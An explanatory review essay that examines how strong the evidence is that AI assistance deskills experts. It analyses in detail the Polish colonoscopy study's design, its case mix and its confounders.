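# How trustworthy is the evidence that AI assistance deskills experts?

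## What deskilling means and what would count as evidence of it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that an expert already had, caused by relying on a tool. The idea is older than the use of artificial intelligence (AI) at work. In 1974, Harry Braverman described it as the splitting of work into standard tasks that need less expertise. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) connects the current worry about doctors to his account.

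Some doctors use AI to help them find small growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. The program analyses the camera's video during the examination and marks whatever looks suspicious. The worry is that after some months of this, an experienced doctor working without the program will find fewer growths than she did before she first used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported a result of this kind from four Polish centres. The share of examinations without AI that found such a growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards.

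Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found that the Polish study was the only direct evidence on doctors' unassisted skill after they had used AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) nevertheless said that the study "shows how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities". The Polish researchers were more cautious, calling their work hypothesis-generating in a reply to several letters, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

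Who is right matters for more than the quality of colonoscopy. Plans for using AI in high-stakes work usually leave a person in charge of the AI, so they depend on oversight capacity, which is people's ability to notice, judge and correct the errors of AI systems they are responsible for. If using AI weakens the skill that oversight requires, the human safeguard gets weaker just as people come to need it.

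### Deskilling and what resembles it

Natali and colleagues distinguish deskilling from upskilling inhibition, where AI removes the chance to learn a skill in the first place. Some papers call this never-skilling, and a plainer name is failure to acquire skill. Scientific American has an example of each. In the example of deskilling, accountants who had worked with a non-AI automated system for more than a decade had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost it. In the other example, a trial at the AI company Anthropic, software engineers who had an AI assistant for a coding task averaged 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, against 67% for engineers who had none. This is a failure to acquire skill rather than deskilling, because the trial didn't show that the engineers had lost any skill they already had.

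To show that an expert has lost skill, a researcher needs a record of how skilled she was before the tool was introduced. A learner has no earlier level, so the researcher has to compare her with other learners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that a clinician with long general experience can also be closer to a learner when she meets a condition she knows very little about.

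Automation bias means following or trusting a machine's wrong output while using the machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. They may not have lost any skill, since they might have read the same images as well as ever without the suggestions.

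The literature often conflates automation bias with deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a Japanese colonoscopy study, calls the over-reliance that might erode skill "automation bias". Natali and colleagues found that some papers treat over-reliance as a cause of deskilling and others as a consequence. A practical way to distinguish automation bias from deskilling is to check whether the AI was on. Automation bias can appear only when the AI is on, while a test for deskilling must measure unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI off.

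A passing drop in effort is harder to separate from a loss of skill, because it lowers unaided performance too. A doctor who knows that the AI program will be back tomorrow might hurry through today's list and find fewer growths. A reminder or a watching colleague might quickly bring her back to her old level, whereas a lost skill would need practice. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation that is mostly about effort. They assume that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when deciding without AI, which doesn't fit well with the word "deskilling" in their title.

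van de Sande and colleagues prefer to speak of skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere, for instance to exposing the whole of the bowel lining. On this account the narrow skill really does fade, but it becomes dangerous only if nobody has preserved it for the day when the AI is missing or misleading. That is a claim about how much the loss matters, and it still needs evidence that there was a loss.

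### What a colonoscopy measures

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining. Polyps are growths on that lining, and doctors remove the kind called adenomas because they can become cancer. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. It can mark only what the camera shows, so the endoscopist still has to steer the camera and bring each fold into view.

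The usual score for colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, so a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. Researchers take ADR seriously because it predicts later cancer. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a large study that linked each 1% increase in ADR to a 3% lower risk of interval cancer, which is cancer that appears between one colonoscopy and the next. Computer-aided detection (CADe) raises ADR while it is on. In one trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, ADR was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it.

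ADR is a product of two quantities:

ADR = (share of patients who have an adenoma) × (share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one)

Only the second factor depends on the doctor, and it varies a lot. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* describes a study in which patients had two colonoscopies in tandem, so that the second could show what the first had missed. Individual endoscopists missed between 17% and 48% of adenomas. If 40% of patients had exactly one adenoma each, the best of these doctors would have an ADR of 0.40 × 0.83, or about 33%, and the worst 0.40 × 0.52, or about 21%.

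If the best doctor's eyesight and care stayed the same but only 25% of her patients had an adenoma, her ADR would be 0.25 × 0.83, which is also about 21%. We therefore can't tell from the ADR alone whether a doctor is much worse or has healthier patients.

Real patient groups differ by at least this much. In *Adenoma and Polyp Detection Rates in Colonoscopy according to Indication* (2017), Boroff, Disbrow and colleagues reviewed 3,436 colonoscopies and found an ADR of 50% in surveillance examinations, which follow up people with earlier growths, against 33% in screening. The gap between age groups in the Polish data was even larger, with an ADR of 35.6% in patients aged 60 and over and 14.8% in younger ones. The make-up of the patients or tasks, such as patients' age and reason for referral, is called case mix.

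For the same reason, ADR figures from different countries are not directly comparable. According to *Correlation between adenoma detection rate and other quality indicators*, the American gastrointestinal endoscopy society counts only screening colonoscopies in average-risk people aged 50 or older, while its European counterpart also counts diagnostic ones. The current American benchmark is 35%, according to *Gastrointestinal Tract Polyp Detection, Tracking, and Surveillance*. Budzyń and colleagues studied diagnostic colonoscopies, and about a quarter of their patients were 45 or younger, so a rate of 28% in that group is not evidence that the doctors were poor to begin with.

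### The comparison that nobody can observe

The causal question is whether experts, after a period of using AI, perform worse without it than they would have at that point if they had never used it.

The second half is the difficult part. Hernán and Robins (2020) explain why in *Causal Inference*, a standard textbook, using the example of Zeus, a patient who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. Whether the transplant killed him depends on whether he would have lived without it. Everyone has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but only one occurs, so researchers can't determine the effect on a single person. They can estimate the average effect on a group if they find other people whose results can stand in for the missing outcomes.

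A before-and-after study, which compares the same people or places before and after a change with no group that went without it, uses the past as the stand-in. Write B for unaided performance before the AI, A for unaided performance after using it, and N for what the same doctors would have done in the later period with no AI. Then

A − B = (A − N) + (N − B)

A before-and-after study measures the difference in experts' performance before and after AI was introduced. That difference combines the effect of AI with any change that would have happened anyway. The study can't separate the two because nobody in the later period went without AI. Attributing the whole difference to AI assumes that performance would otherwise have stayed the same.

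In the Polish case, B was 28.4% and A was 22.4%. These rates are consistent with each of the following values of N, which are invented for illustration. If the doctors' ADR would have fallen to 25% that winter without any AI, then AI accounts for 2.6 points of the fall and something else for 3.4. If N was 22%, AI did no harm. If the later patients would have pushed ADR up to 30%, AI lowered it by 7.6 points, more than the reported six.

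A confounder is something other than the AI that changed the result and is mistaken for the AI's effect. A shift in case mix is the obvious candidate. Two other sources of error are less obvious:

- Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be closer to average when someone repeats them. The Health Foundation's *Why before-and-after analyses can give misleading results* (2018) describes this as a standard trap in evaluating care. A clinic that happened to have an excellent autumn will probably look worse in winter whatever it installs.
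- The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour because people know that someone is observing them. Doctors who look harder while a new project is counting their results, and relax later, would produce a decline with no loss of skill.

Goodacre (2015), in *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, gives a medical example of this problem. Before-and-after data suggested that clot-dissolving drugs could reduce deaths from cardiac arrest, but a later randomised trial found no reduction in deaths and more bleeding inside the skull.

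### What each design rules out

Surveys are the weakest evidence because they measure worry. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) had 1,692 respondents. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA*, a news report on the survey, 88% had some concern about skill loss, but only 28% were concerned about their own. Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), from a company that sells to hospitals, found that 77% of doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. These opinions are very little evidence of actual skill, since clinicians can misjudge their own. An endoscopist is aware only of the growths she sees, so, as *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* notes, she can believe that she is extremely good while being extremely poor.

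| Design | What it compares | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Opinions about skill | Nothing, as far as performance goes | Whether anyone's performance changed |
| Before-and-after study | The same doctors, earlier and later | Lasting differences between doctors | Anything else that changed over the same months |
| Concurrent control | Change with AI against change without it, over the same period | Changes that affect both groups equally, such as season or national policy | Differences between the groups that make them drift apart |
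| Randomised trial | Groups that chance has sorted | Systematic differences between groups, including ones nobody thought of | Bad luck when there are few doctors, and why performance fell |

The most important step is from a before-and-after study to one with a concurrent control, which is a comparison group observed over the same period that did not get the change. This design gives an estimate of N − B. If ADR fell by six points where doctors had AI and by four where they did not, the best estimate of the effect is a fall of two points. Cochrane EPOC's *What study designs should be included in an EPOC review*, guidance for people who review research on how health care is organised, strongly discourages using before-and-after studies without controls because it is "difficult, if not impossible to attribute causation from such studies". It also notes that controlled versions still carry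 a high risk of bias, and calls for at least two sites with the change and two without.

When there is no control group, an interrupted time series is a partial substitute. Researchers take several measurements before AI is introduced and several after (the Cochrane minimum is three of each), then check whether the results depart from the existing trend. This helps them avoid mistaking a slow decline that had already begun for an effect of AI, but it cannot rule out the effect of another event in the same month.

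Randomised trials give the strongest evidence of deskilling if they assign doctors or whole centres, rather than patients, to use AI. Most trials of computer-aided detection (CADe) assign patients, so the same doctor works with the software for some and without it for others. That design measures how much the software helps while it is on, but it can't measure deskilling because every doctor in the trial has used AI. Assigning doctors or centres makes a trial expensive because of clustering: results from the same doctor or centre tend to be alike, so many cases count as fewer independent ones. For example, a thousand colonoscopies by ten doctors provide less information about doctors in general than a thousand independent ones would.

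Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in an order set by chance. These trials need fewer doctors because each serves as their own comparison. But if AI does weaken a skill, doctors who start with AI may carry the loss into their AI-free period, which makes those who start without it the most informative part of the trial.

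The following checks are for assessing a report that AI has deskilled a group of experts. A reader can do the early ones with little more than the paper itself but needs other studies for the later ones.

1. Did the researchers measure unaided performance, in people who already had the skill?
2. Did the patients or tasks change between the periods?
3. Could chance explain the difference, after allowing for clustering and regression to the mean?
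4. Did observation, workload or effort change at the same time as the AI arrived?
5. Do other studies of the same task agree, especially those with a concurrent control?
6. Do randomised experiments that take the AI away show the same fall?
7. Did people lose skill, or did they trust a wrong AI while it was running?
8. Does the loss last, in this field or in others with longer experience of automation?
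9. Would a study that found no loss have reached print, and would anyone have cited it?

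## The Polish colonoscopy study and what it reported

In late 2021, four Polish endoscopy centres were taking part in ACCEPT (Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention), a trial of whether detection software improves national screening programmes. Each centre installed the software for the trial on a known date. Budzyń and colleagues later used the centres' records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before that date with those done without AI in roughly the three months after it. Their paper appeared online in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 12 August 2025.

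### How the study worked

*Artificial intelligence in Colonoscopy for canCEr PrevenTion (ACCEPT)*, Clínic Barcelona's summary of the project, describes a cluster-randomised design in which each day is a cluster. The AI processor starts automatically on AI days and stays off on the other days.

The trial is for people attending screening, according to its entry in a Japanese trial registry, ganjoho.jp's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy for Cancer Prevention* (2021). But the switch applied to everyone, so patients who came for a diagnostic colonoscopy also had it with or without AI depending on the date, and the deskilling study is about these patients. Deskilling was not one of the trial's registered aims. The entry lists 14 secondary outcomes, including a "learning effect of using AI", but doesn't include a loss of unaided skill.

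The study covers colonoscopies from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022 at four centres, which the researchers numbered to keep them anonymous. AI arrived on 25 November at Centre 1, 26 November at Centre 4, 7 December at Centre 3 and 14 December at Centre 2. The "before" period at each centre ended when AI arrived. The researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after that, to give the doctors time to get used to the software, and sorted the rest by whether AI was off or on.

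| Group | When | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma | ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | From 8 September 2021 until AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, AI off | From the 101st colonoscopy until 9 March 2022 | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, AI on | The same period | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Nineteen endoscopists, 16 physicians and three surgeons, did these examinations. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The study included only doctors who had worked in both periods, so weaker colleagues joining later can't have caused the fall.

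The researchers excluded patients who couldn't safely have tissue removed, were pregnant, had come in because of a known growth, or had inflammatory bowel disease or earlier bowel surgery. Two of the researchers collected the data from the written examination reports between April and October 2022.

It is less clear how the remaining patients were selected. Budzyń and colleagues say they included all diagnostic colonoscopies apart from these exclusions. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, says that their paper doesn't describe the selection in detail and that some of the later patients without AI may not have been randomised to that group. The four centres also contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period, which is remarkably even for separate clinics. This could be a coincidence, but a target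 of about 200 per centre would explain it more easily, though Budzyń and colleagues don't mention one.

### What the randomisation covers

The study sits inside a randomised trial, but its main result is not a randomised comparison. Days were randomly assigned to have AI on or off only after the software was installed, so the randomised comparison is between the last two rows of the table, 22.4% with AI off and 25.3% with AI on. It estimates how much the software helps while it is running. The difference is 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.5 to 7.5 by a simple calculation from the published counts, so these data alone don't establish that the software helped.

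The headline comparison is between the first two rows. It was not randomised, because all 19 doctors went from working without AI to working with it on some days. To randomise exposure, the researchers would have had to draw lots to decide which centres started in November and which waited until March. The deskilling result therefore comes from a before-and-after study with no concurrent control.

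The doctors also never stopped using AI, but had it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues' reply to critics describes a lower ADR "once AI was withdrawn", which wrongly suggests that someone took the software away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out the continued use in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial that shares an author with the Polish study. They suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI completely.

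The paper's phrase "continuous exposure" is also a strong description of what the doctors experienced. The 734 colonoscopies with AI come to about 39 per doctor, and the 400 dropped colonoscopies would add about 21 each if AI had been on for all of them. Some doctors will also have used AI on screening patients, but the paper doesn't report how much any of them had used it by the time their unaided work was measured. An effect this large after perhaps 40 to 60 examinations, in people who had each done thousands, would be a surprisingly fast loss of skill, so a change of habit is easier to believe.

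### What fell

The share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found an adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −10.5 to −1.6), or about a fifth in relative terms. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about 184 of the 648 later patients. They found one in 145, so the result amounts to a difference of about 39 patients.

The paper also gives the result as an odds ratio. Before AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 patients and none in 569, so the odds were 226/569, or 0.40. Afterwards the odds were 145/503, or 0.29. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.73, where 1 would mean no change.

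Budzyń and colleagues then adjusted for differences between the patients. They tested each possible factor alone and kept those that were statistically significant: the patient's sex, whether the patient was 60 or older, and whether there were alarm symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss. This step excluded bowel preparation, sedation, centre and the doctor's experience. The model also allowed for differences between doctors.

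The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69, with a confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Applied to the starting rate of 28.4%, that ratio gives an ADR of about 21.5%. Adjustment therefore made the fall slightly larger, which suggests that the factors adjusted for don't explain it.

ADR in this study includes cancers as well as adenomas. It excludes sessile serrated lesions, another growth that can become cancer, because the large studies linking ADR to later cancer excluded them. Replying to a critic, Budzyń and colleagues agree that the decline might have been bigger with these lesions included, since finding them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested that.

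### What did not clearly change

The other outcomes look more reassuring, though most of them are too imprecise to settle much.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. The confidence interval for the difference, −0.01 to 0.24, just includes zero, and the paper reports the change as not statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence against a decline. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy is the ADR multiplied by the average number found in patients who had any. It fell by about a fifth, as the ADR did, so it is largely a noisier measure of the same fall.

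In patients with at least one adenoma, the doctors found an average of 1.91 before AI was introduced and 1.92 after. This is weak evidence against deskilling. If doctors were overlooking a larger share of adenomas, they should miss some in patients who have several, which would lower the average. If fewer of the later patients had adenomas, the average could easily stay the same. But the confidence interval for the difference is −0.36 to 0.34, so a modest drop can't be ruled out.

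Detection of advanced adenomas, the ones closer to becoming cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. If it had also fallen by a fifth, the later figure would have been about 0.05, and the study was too small to rule that out. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after, far too few to compare. At most, these figures show that detection of the most dangerous growths did not visibly decline. They are consistent with doctors missing mainly small adenomas, but also with no change in anyone's skill.

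### The days with AI on

With the software running, the doctors had an ADR of 25.3%, about three points lower than before they had the software. Chance could explain the gap (adjusted odds ratio 0.80, interval 0.63 to 1.02), but the result is still strange for a tool meant to raise ADR.

Budzyń and colleagues think their result may point to a flaw in the randomised trials of detection software. They cite an analysis of 20 such trials in which AI raised ADR by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If doctors in those trials did worse without AI because they were using it on other patients, the trials exaggerated the benefit. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking each trial's design, including whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations had been exposed to AI.

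A simpler possibility is that something lowered ADR on all days in the later period, with or without AI. The AI-on days allow a rough estimate of how much, if we assume that exposure to AI did not harm the doctors' work on those days. If the software gave no help either, their ADR without any exposure would have been about 25.3% in these later patients, and deskilling would account for three of the six points. The researchers cite a trial in which the same software raised ADR by about a fifth. If it did that in Poland, the rate without exposure would have been about 21% (25.3/1.2). That is below the 22.4% the doctors actually achieved, so there would be no fall left for deskilling to explain.

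This estimate's first assumption is weak, because doctors who have become less attentive might well do worse on AI days too. In that case, deskilling could account for more than three points. The margins of error are also wide. Even so, the figure for AI days is a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole six-point drop.

### How the researchers interpret it

Budzyń and colleagues assume that the doctors lost motivation and focus, and attribute this to over-reliance on AI, but they didn't measure attention. They cite one experiment in which eye movements during colonoscopy decreased when AI was in use, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. These experiments make the explanation plausible, but their participants either had AI help or expected it, so the results don't show that the inattention continues when doctors know the software is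 off.

The researchers have expressed different levels of confidence in different settings. The paper's conclusion is that exposure to AI "might reduce" ADR. Budzyń and Romańczyk told a medical news service, in an article carried by The Hospitalist, that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior" after "long-term AI use". The data better support the more cautious position in their December 2025 reply to letters in the journal. There, they and their co-author Yuichi Mori wrote that the field needed high-quality studies "to determine whether this effect is genuine", called their work hypothesis-generating, and said they had not designed the study to provide definitive conclusions.

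To the paper's call for randomised crossover trials, the reply adds a request for particular care over control conditions and the effects of time.

### The limitations they list

The paper openly lists its weaknesses, and most later criticism starts from that list. The study covered one AI system and 19 experienced doctors, so the result may not generalise widely. There are also concerns about precision, since the researchers made no sample size calculation and some doctors did so few examinations that their individual results mean little. The fall appeared in all four centres but varied greatly in size, and the paper gives regression to the mean as a possible reason for the large falls at the better-performing centres.

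A more damaging gap is that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the colonoscope back out. Without it, we can't tell whether the doctors spent less time looking or looked just as long and saw less. The doctors also weren't blinded, since they could see whether the software was marking the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in a few months, so an unrelated drift in skill probably didn't cause the fall in detection rate. But that is also a reason to doubt that AI could have eroded their skill so quickly. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made this point on the day of publication in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. He suggested that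 the doctors might have changed their habits instead.

The researchers also accept that the two groups of patients may not have been comparable. The centres did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. They attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists.

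## Checking whether the patients changed

The suspension of screening came only weeks after AI arrived at the centres. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after AI arrived, so most of the later ones they kept almost certainly date from after the suspension, which lasted until December 2022. Comparing the centres before and after AI is therefore nearly the same as comparing them before and after they began taking extra patients from their waiting lists.

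The suspension coincided with a change in who paid for screening. Poland's health ministry funded the programme until the end of 2021. The National Health Fund was to take over, but the regulation that added screening to its services took effect only on 30 June 2022.

Extra patients can lower ADR without any doctor getting worse. Suppose a centre's usual patients have an ADR of 28%. For every two of them, the centre starts seeing one patient from a waiting list, a group with an ADR of 16%. Its overall ADR falls to (2 × 28 + 16)/3, or 24%, even though its doctors are looking just as carefully.

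### How the two groups differed

The patients examined without AI differed between the two periods in several ways, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

| Characteristic | Before AI | After, AI off | Likely effect on ADR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median age (middle half of patients) | 62 (46–70) | 59 (44–70) | Lower |
| Men | 38.0% | 45.4% | Higher |
| Sedated | 77.1% | 81.9% | Little or none |
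| Referred for alarm symptoms | 12.5% | 12.0% | Little or none |
| Surveillance after earlier growths | 15.0% | 17.1% | Higher |
| Positive test for blood in stool | 2.6% | 1.7% | Slightly lower |
| Change in bowel habit or diarrhoea | 34.8% | 29.3% | Higher, as these patients have few adenomas |
| Unknown reason for referral | 35.1% | 39.8% | Unknown |

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the fall in ADR is more striking because the later group had more men and more sedated patients, both of which would normally raise ADR. They are right about men, but the effect is small. ADR in this study was 30.2% for men and 22.6% for women, so a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the share of men would raise overall ADR by only about half a percentage point. ADR barely differed with sedation, at 25.9% in sedated patients and 25.1% in the rest.

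Younger age lowers ADR, and the researchers don't mention this when they make the point about men. The paper doesn't give the number of patients under 60 in each period, but the later group's median age was 59, so at least half of that group was under 60. The whole study had 687 patients under 60, so they made up at most 46% of the earlier group. Shifting four or five percent of patients from the older group, with an ADR of 35.6%, to the younger one, with an ADR of 14.8%, lowers the overall ADR by about one percentage point. The effects of age and sex therefore roughly cancel out, which helps to explain why adjusting for them barely changed the result.

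That adjustment was coarse, though. The statistical model had only two age bands, under 60 and 60 or over, so it treated patients of 25 and 59 as equally likely to have an adenoma, although their risks differ. *Age Inflection Points of Colorectal Adenoma Risk in Young Adults* (Ding and Lin, 2026) covered 3,959 people aged 18 to 44 at a Beijing hospital, most of whom had symptoms. ADR rose from about 4.6% in those under 30 to 19.8% in those aged 40 to 44. The older band isn't uniform either. *Variation of Adenoma Prevalence by Age, Sex, Race, and Colon Location* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2013) covered nearly 21,000 Californians who had screening colonoscopies. The share with an adenoma rose from 25% of men in their early fifties to 39% of men aged 70 or over, and from 15% to 26% for women.

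The coarse age bands could hide a shift toward younger patients. The youngest quarter of the Polish patients were 46 or under in the earlier period and 44 or under in the later one. In Ding and Lin's data, each year of age raised the odds of an adenoma by about 9%. At that rate, if the later under-60s were two years younger on average, an ADR of 14.8% would fall to 12.7%, which would lower the ADR for the whole study by about one point. That is probably an overestimate, since the 9% figure comes from people under 45. Better adjustment for age might therefore remove another point of the fall, but it is unlikely to remove six points.

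The reason for referral could matter more. The model separated alarm symptoms from everything else, so it grouped surveillance patients with people who had diarrhoea. Boroff and colleagues found an ADR of 50% in surveillance patients and 22% in those with a change in bowel habit, and both rates still differed from that of screening patients after they controlled for age and sex. In Poland the recorded reasons shifted, if anything, towards patients with more adenomas. The Polish paper gives a p-value of 0.0090 for this change, but a chi-squared test on the printed counts gives about 0.09. The printed p-value therefore looks like a misprint, and the recorded change may be due to chance.

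But for more than a third of the patients the reason is unknown, and the mix of patients in a group that large could have changed a lot. As an extreme case, suppose half of the earlier unknowns were surveillance patients and half had bowel-habit changes, while all the later ones had bowel-habit changes. At the rates Boroff and colleagues found, ADR would drop from 36% to 22% in the unknown group and by about five points in the whole study. Nothing suggests that such a drastic change happened, but the published table can't exclude it.

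Zhou calls differences between the two patient populations a major concern and thinks some confounding probably remains after the adjustment. Sánchez also lists case mix, season and longer-term trends among the explanations that haven't been ruled out. Budzyń and colleagues don't discuss the patients in their reply to critics.

### Could the added patients explain the whole fall?

The later period had 587 more eligible colonoscopies than the earlier one. Suppose that 795 of the later patients were just like the earlier ones, that the other 587 came from the waiting lists, and that the doctors were exactly as good as before. For unaided ADR to fall to 22.4%, the added patients' ADR, x, has to satisfy

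(795 × 28.4% + 587 × x) / 1,382 = 22.4%

which gives an x of about 14%. That is a believable number. It is close to the 14.8% that the study found in patients under 60. It also lies between two figures in *Colorectal Cancer and Precursor Lesion Prevalence in Adults Younger Than 50 Years*, a study of people without symptoms: that study found adenomas in 10.5% of those under 50 and 21.9% of those aged 50 or over.

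The resemblance to the under-60s is partly misleading. The added patients can't all have been under 60, because the median age would then have dropped much further than from 62 to 59. If half of the later patients and 46% of the earlier ones were under 60, then about 56% of the added patients were. At the study's rates for the two age bands, the added patients would have an ADR of about 24%. For their ADR to be 14%, they would also have to be healthier than other patients in the same age band. This could be true of people who had waited a long time, if doctors had seen the more worrying cases first, but the paper has no data on it.

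The calculation also depends on how many patients were added. The centres were doing about twice as many examinations a day as before, if we include the 400 colonoscopies that the researchers dropped and adjust for the slightly longer later period. Added patients would then make up half of the later group, and an ADR of about 16% among them would be low enough to explain the fall in the overall rate. This assumes that all 400 were diagnostic examinations of the kind the study covers.

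A more serious problem is that the centres' colonoscopy counts from before AI arrived are nearly equal, ranging from 197 to 201. This is odder because AI arrived on different dates, so the earlier period lasted 78 days at Centre 1 and 97 at Centre 2. The later counts of colonoscopies done without AI, found by subtraction from each centre's total, are 157, 110, 192 and 189, which is the kind of spread one would expect from four separate clinics.

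If the researchers stopped at about 200 records per centre, the centres did more than 795 eligible colonoscopies in the earlier period, and fewer than 587 of the later patients were additional. If the true earlier total was above about 1,090, the added patients would make up less than 21% of the later group, too few to account for the whole fall even if none of them had an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues evidently believed that the counts were comparable, since they treat the increase as real. But a capped sample would undermine this calculation and raise the question of how they chose the 200 records at each centre.

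The sample also seems to have changed slightly between versions of the study, though not enough to matter. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, a review, gives the later ADR as 22.1% instead of 22.4%, apparently from an earlier version. The confidence interval it quotes implies about 660 patients in the later period, compared with 648 in the published paper.

### Would missed adenomas leave a different trace?

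In patients with at least one adenoma, the average number found stayed at about 1.9. To know how much this counts against deskilling, we need to estimate how much missed adenomas should have lowered that average.

Adenomas are unevenly spread: most patients have none and a few have many. A standard model for counts like this is the negative binomial distribution, in which the share of patients with no adenoma found is

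(1 + m/k)^(−k)

Here m is the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy, and k describes how evenly they are spread across patients, with a smaller k meaning a more uneven spread. Before AI, m was 0.54 and 71.6% of patients had none found, which fits a k of about 0.37.

If the doctors missed adenomas at random, each with the same probability, m would fall and k would stay the same. For the share of patients with no adenomas found to rise to 77.6%, as it did, m would have to fall to about 0.36. Dividing 0.36 by the new ADR of 22.4% gives about 1.6 adenomas per positive patient, well below the 1.92 that the doctors found. Under this model, the doctors would have to miss about a third of the adenomas they used to find for ADR to fall by a fifth, because a patient with several adenomas still counts as positive if the doctor finds one.

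This seems to be only weak evidence that the patients changed. The predicted drop is about 0.3, and the study's confidence interval allows a drop of up to 0.34. Lower-risk patients also tend to have fewer adenomas when they have any. Boroff and colleagues' averages work out at about 1.8 per positive patient in screening and 2.3 in surveillance. If the 587 added patients had an ADR of 14% and the same k, the model predicts an average of about 1.8 for the whole later group. The two explanations therefore predict averages of 1.6 and 1.8, and the study was far too small to distinguish between them.

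Endoscopists also may not miss adenomas at random. If an endoscopist rushed a few examinations and found nothing in them, but did the rest as well as before, ADR would fall while the average number of adenomas found per positive patient would barely change.

The steady rate of advanced adenomas also fits a change in patients. In *Medicare Under Age 65 and Medicaid Patients Have Poorer Bowel Preparations*, an American study, patients referred for diagnosis had lower odds of having an adenoma, but no clear difference in their odds of having an advanced one. More patients like these could lower ADR while leaving the rate of advanced adenomas roughly the same, as could doctors becoming less attentive to small growths.

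### The same patients on AI days

The AI-assisted colonoscopies provide a way to avoid the waiting-list problem. They took place in the same months as the later colonoscopies without AI, and the date determined whether a patient's colonoscopy used AI, so the two groups should have a similar case mix.

If AI raised the rate by 20%, as it did in the trial of this device, the 25.3% on AI days implies that unexposed doctors would have had a rate of about 21% without it. The whole fall would then be due to the change in patients, or to something else that affected every day in the later period, rather than to deskilling.

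The result depends heavily on the 20% figure for the software's benefit. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which detection software raised ADR by 21%, with a confidence interval from 15% to 28%. Any benefit above about 13% would leave none of the fall for deskilling to explain, because 25.3 is 1.13 times 22.4, and the whole interval is above that. But software often does less in routine practice than in trials. At Zhou's own hospital, Stanford, a three-month trial of another device found an ADR of 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and Budzyń and colleagues note in their reply that many observational studies have found no benefit. If the software had no benefit in Poland either, deskilling would still account for about half of the fall.

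The estimate also assumes that the trials measured the benefit correctly and that exposure to AI did no harm on AI days. Even if the benefit were exactly 20%, sampling error could put the 21% estimate off by about 3 percentage points in either direction, because there were only 734 colonoscopies on AI days.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Budzyń and colleagues in effect answer the objection about patients by showing that the fall in ADR remained after adjustment. When they split the patients by reason for referral, ADR fell in all five groups, by between 4.2 percentage points (patients with bowel-habit changes) and 20.8 (those with a positive stool test). None of these falls was statistically significant alone, but a change only in the proportions of the five groups wouldn't produce them.

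The researchers also split the patients by age and sex. ADR fell by 6.7 points in women under 60, 8.0 in men under 60 and 8.1 in women aged 60 or over. In men aged 60 or over it rose by 1.6 points. The printed interval for this last group, −9.8 to 3.0, isn't centred on 1.6, so it probably contains a misprint. When the researchers say that the stratified results support them, they mean that ADR fell in three of the four groups.

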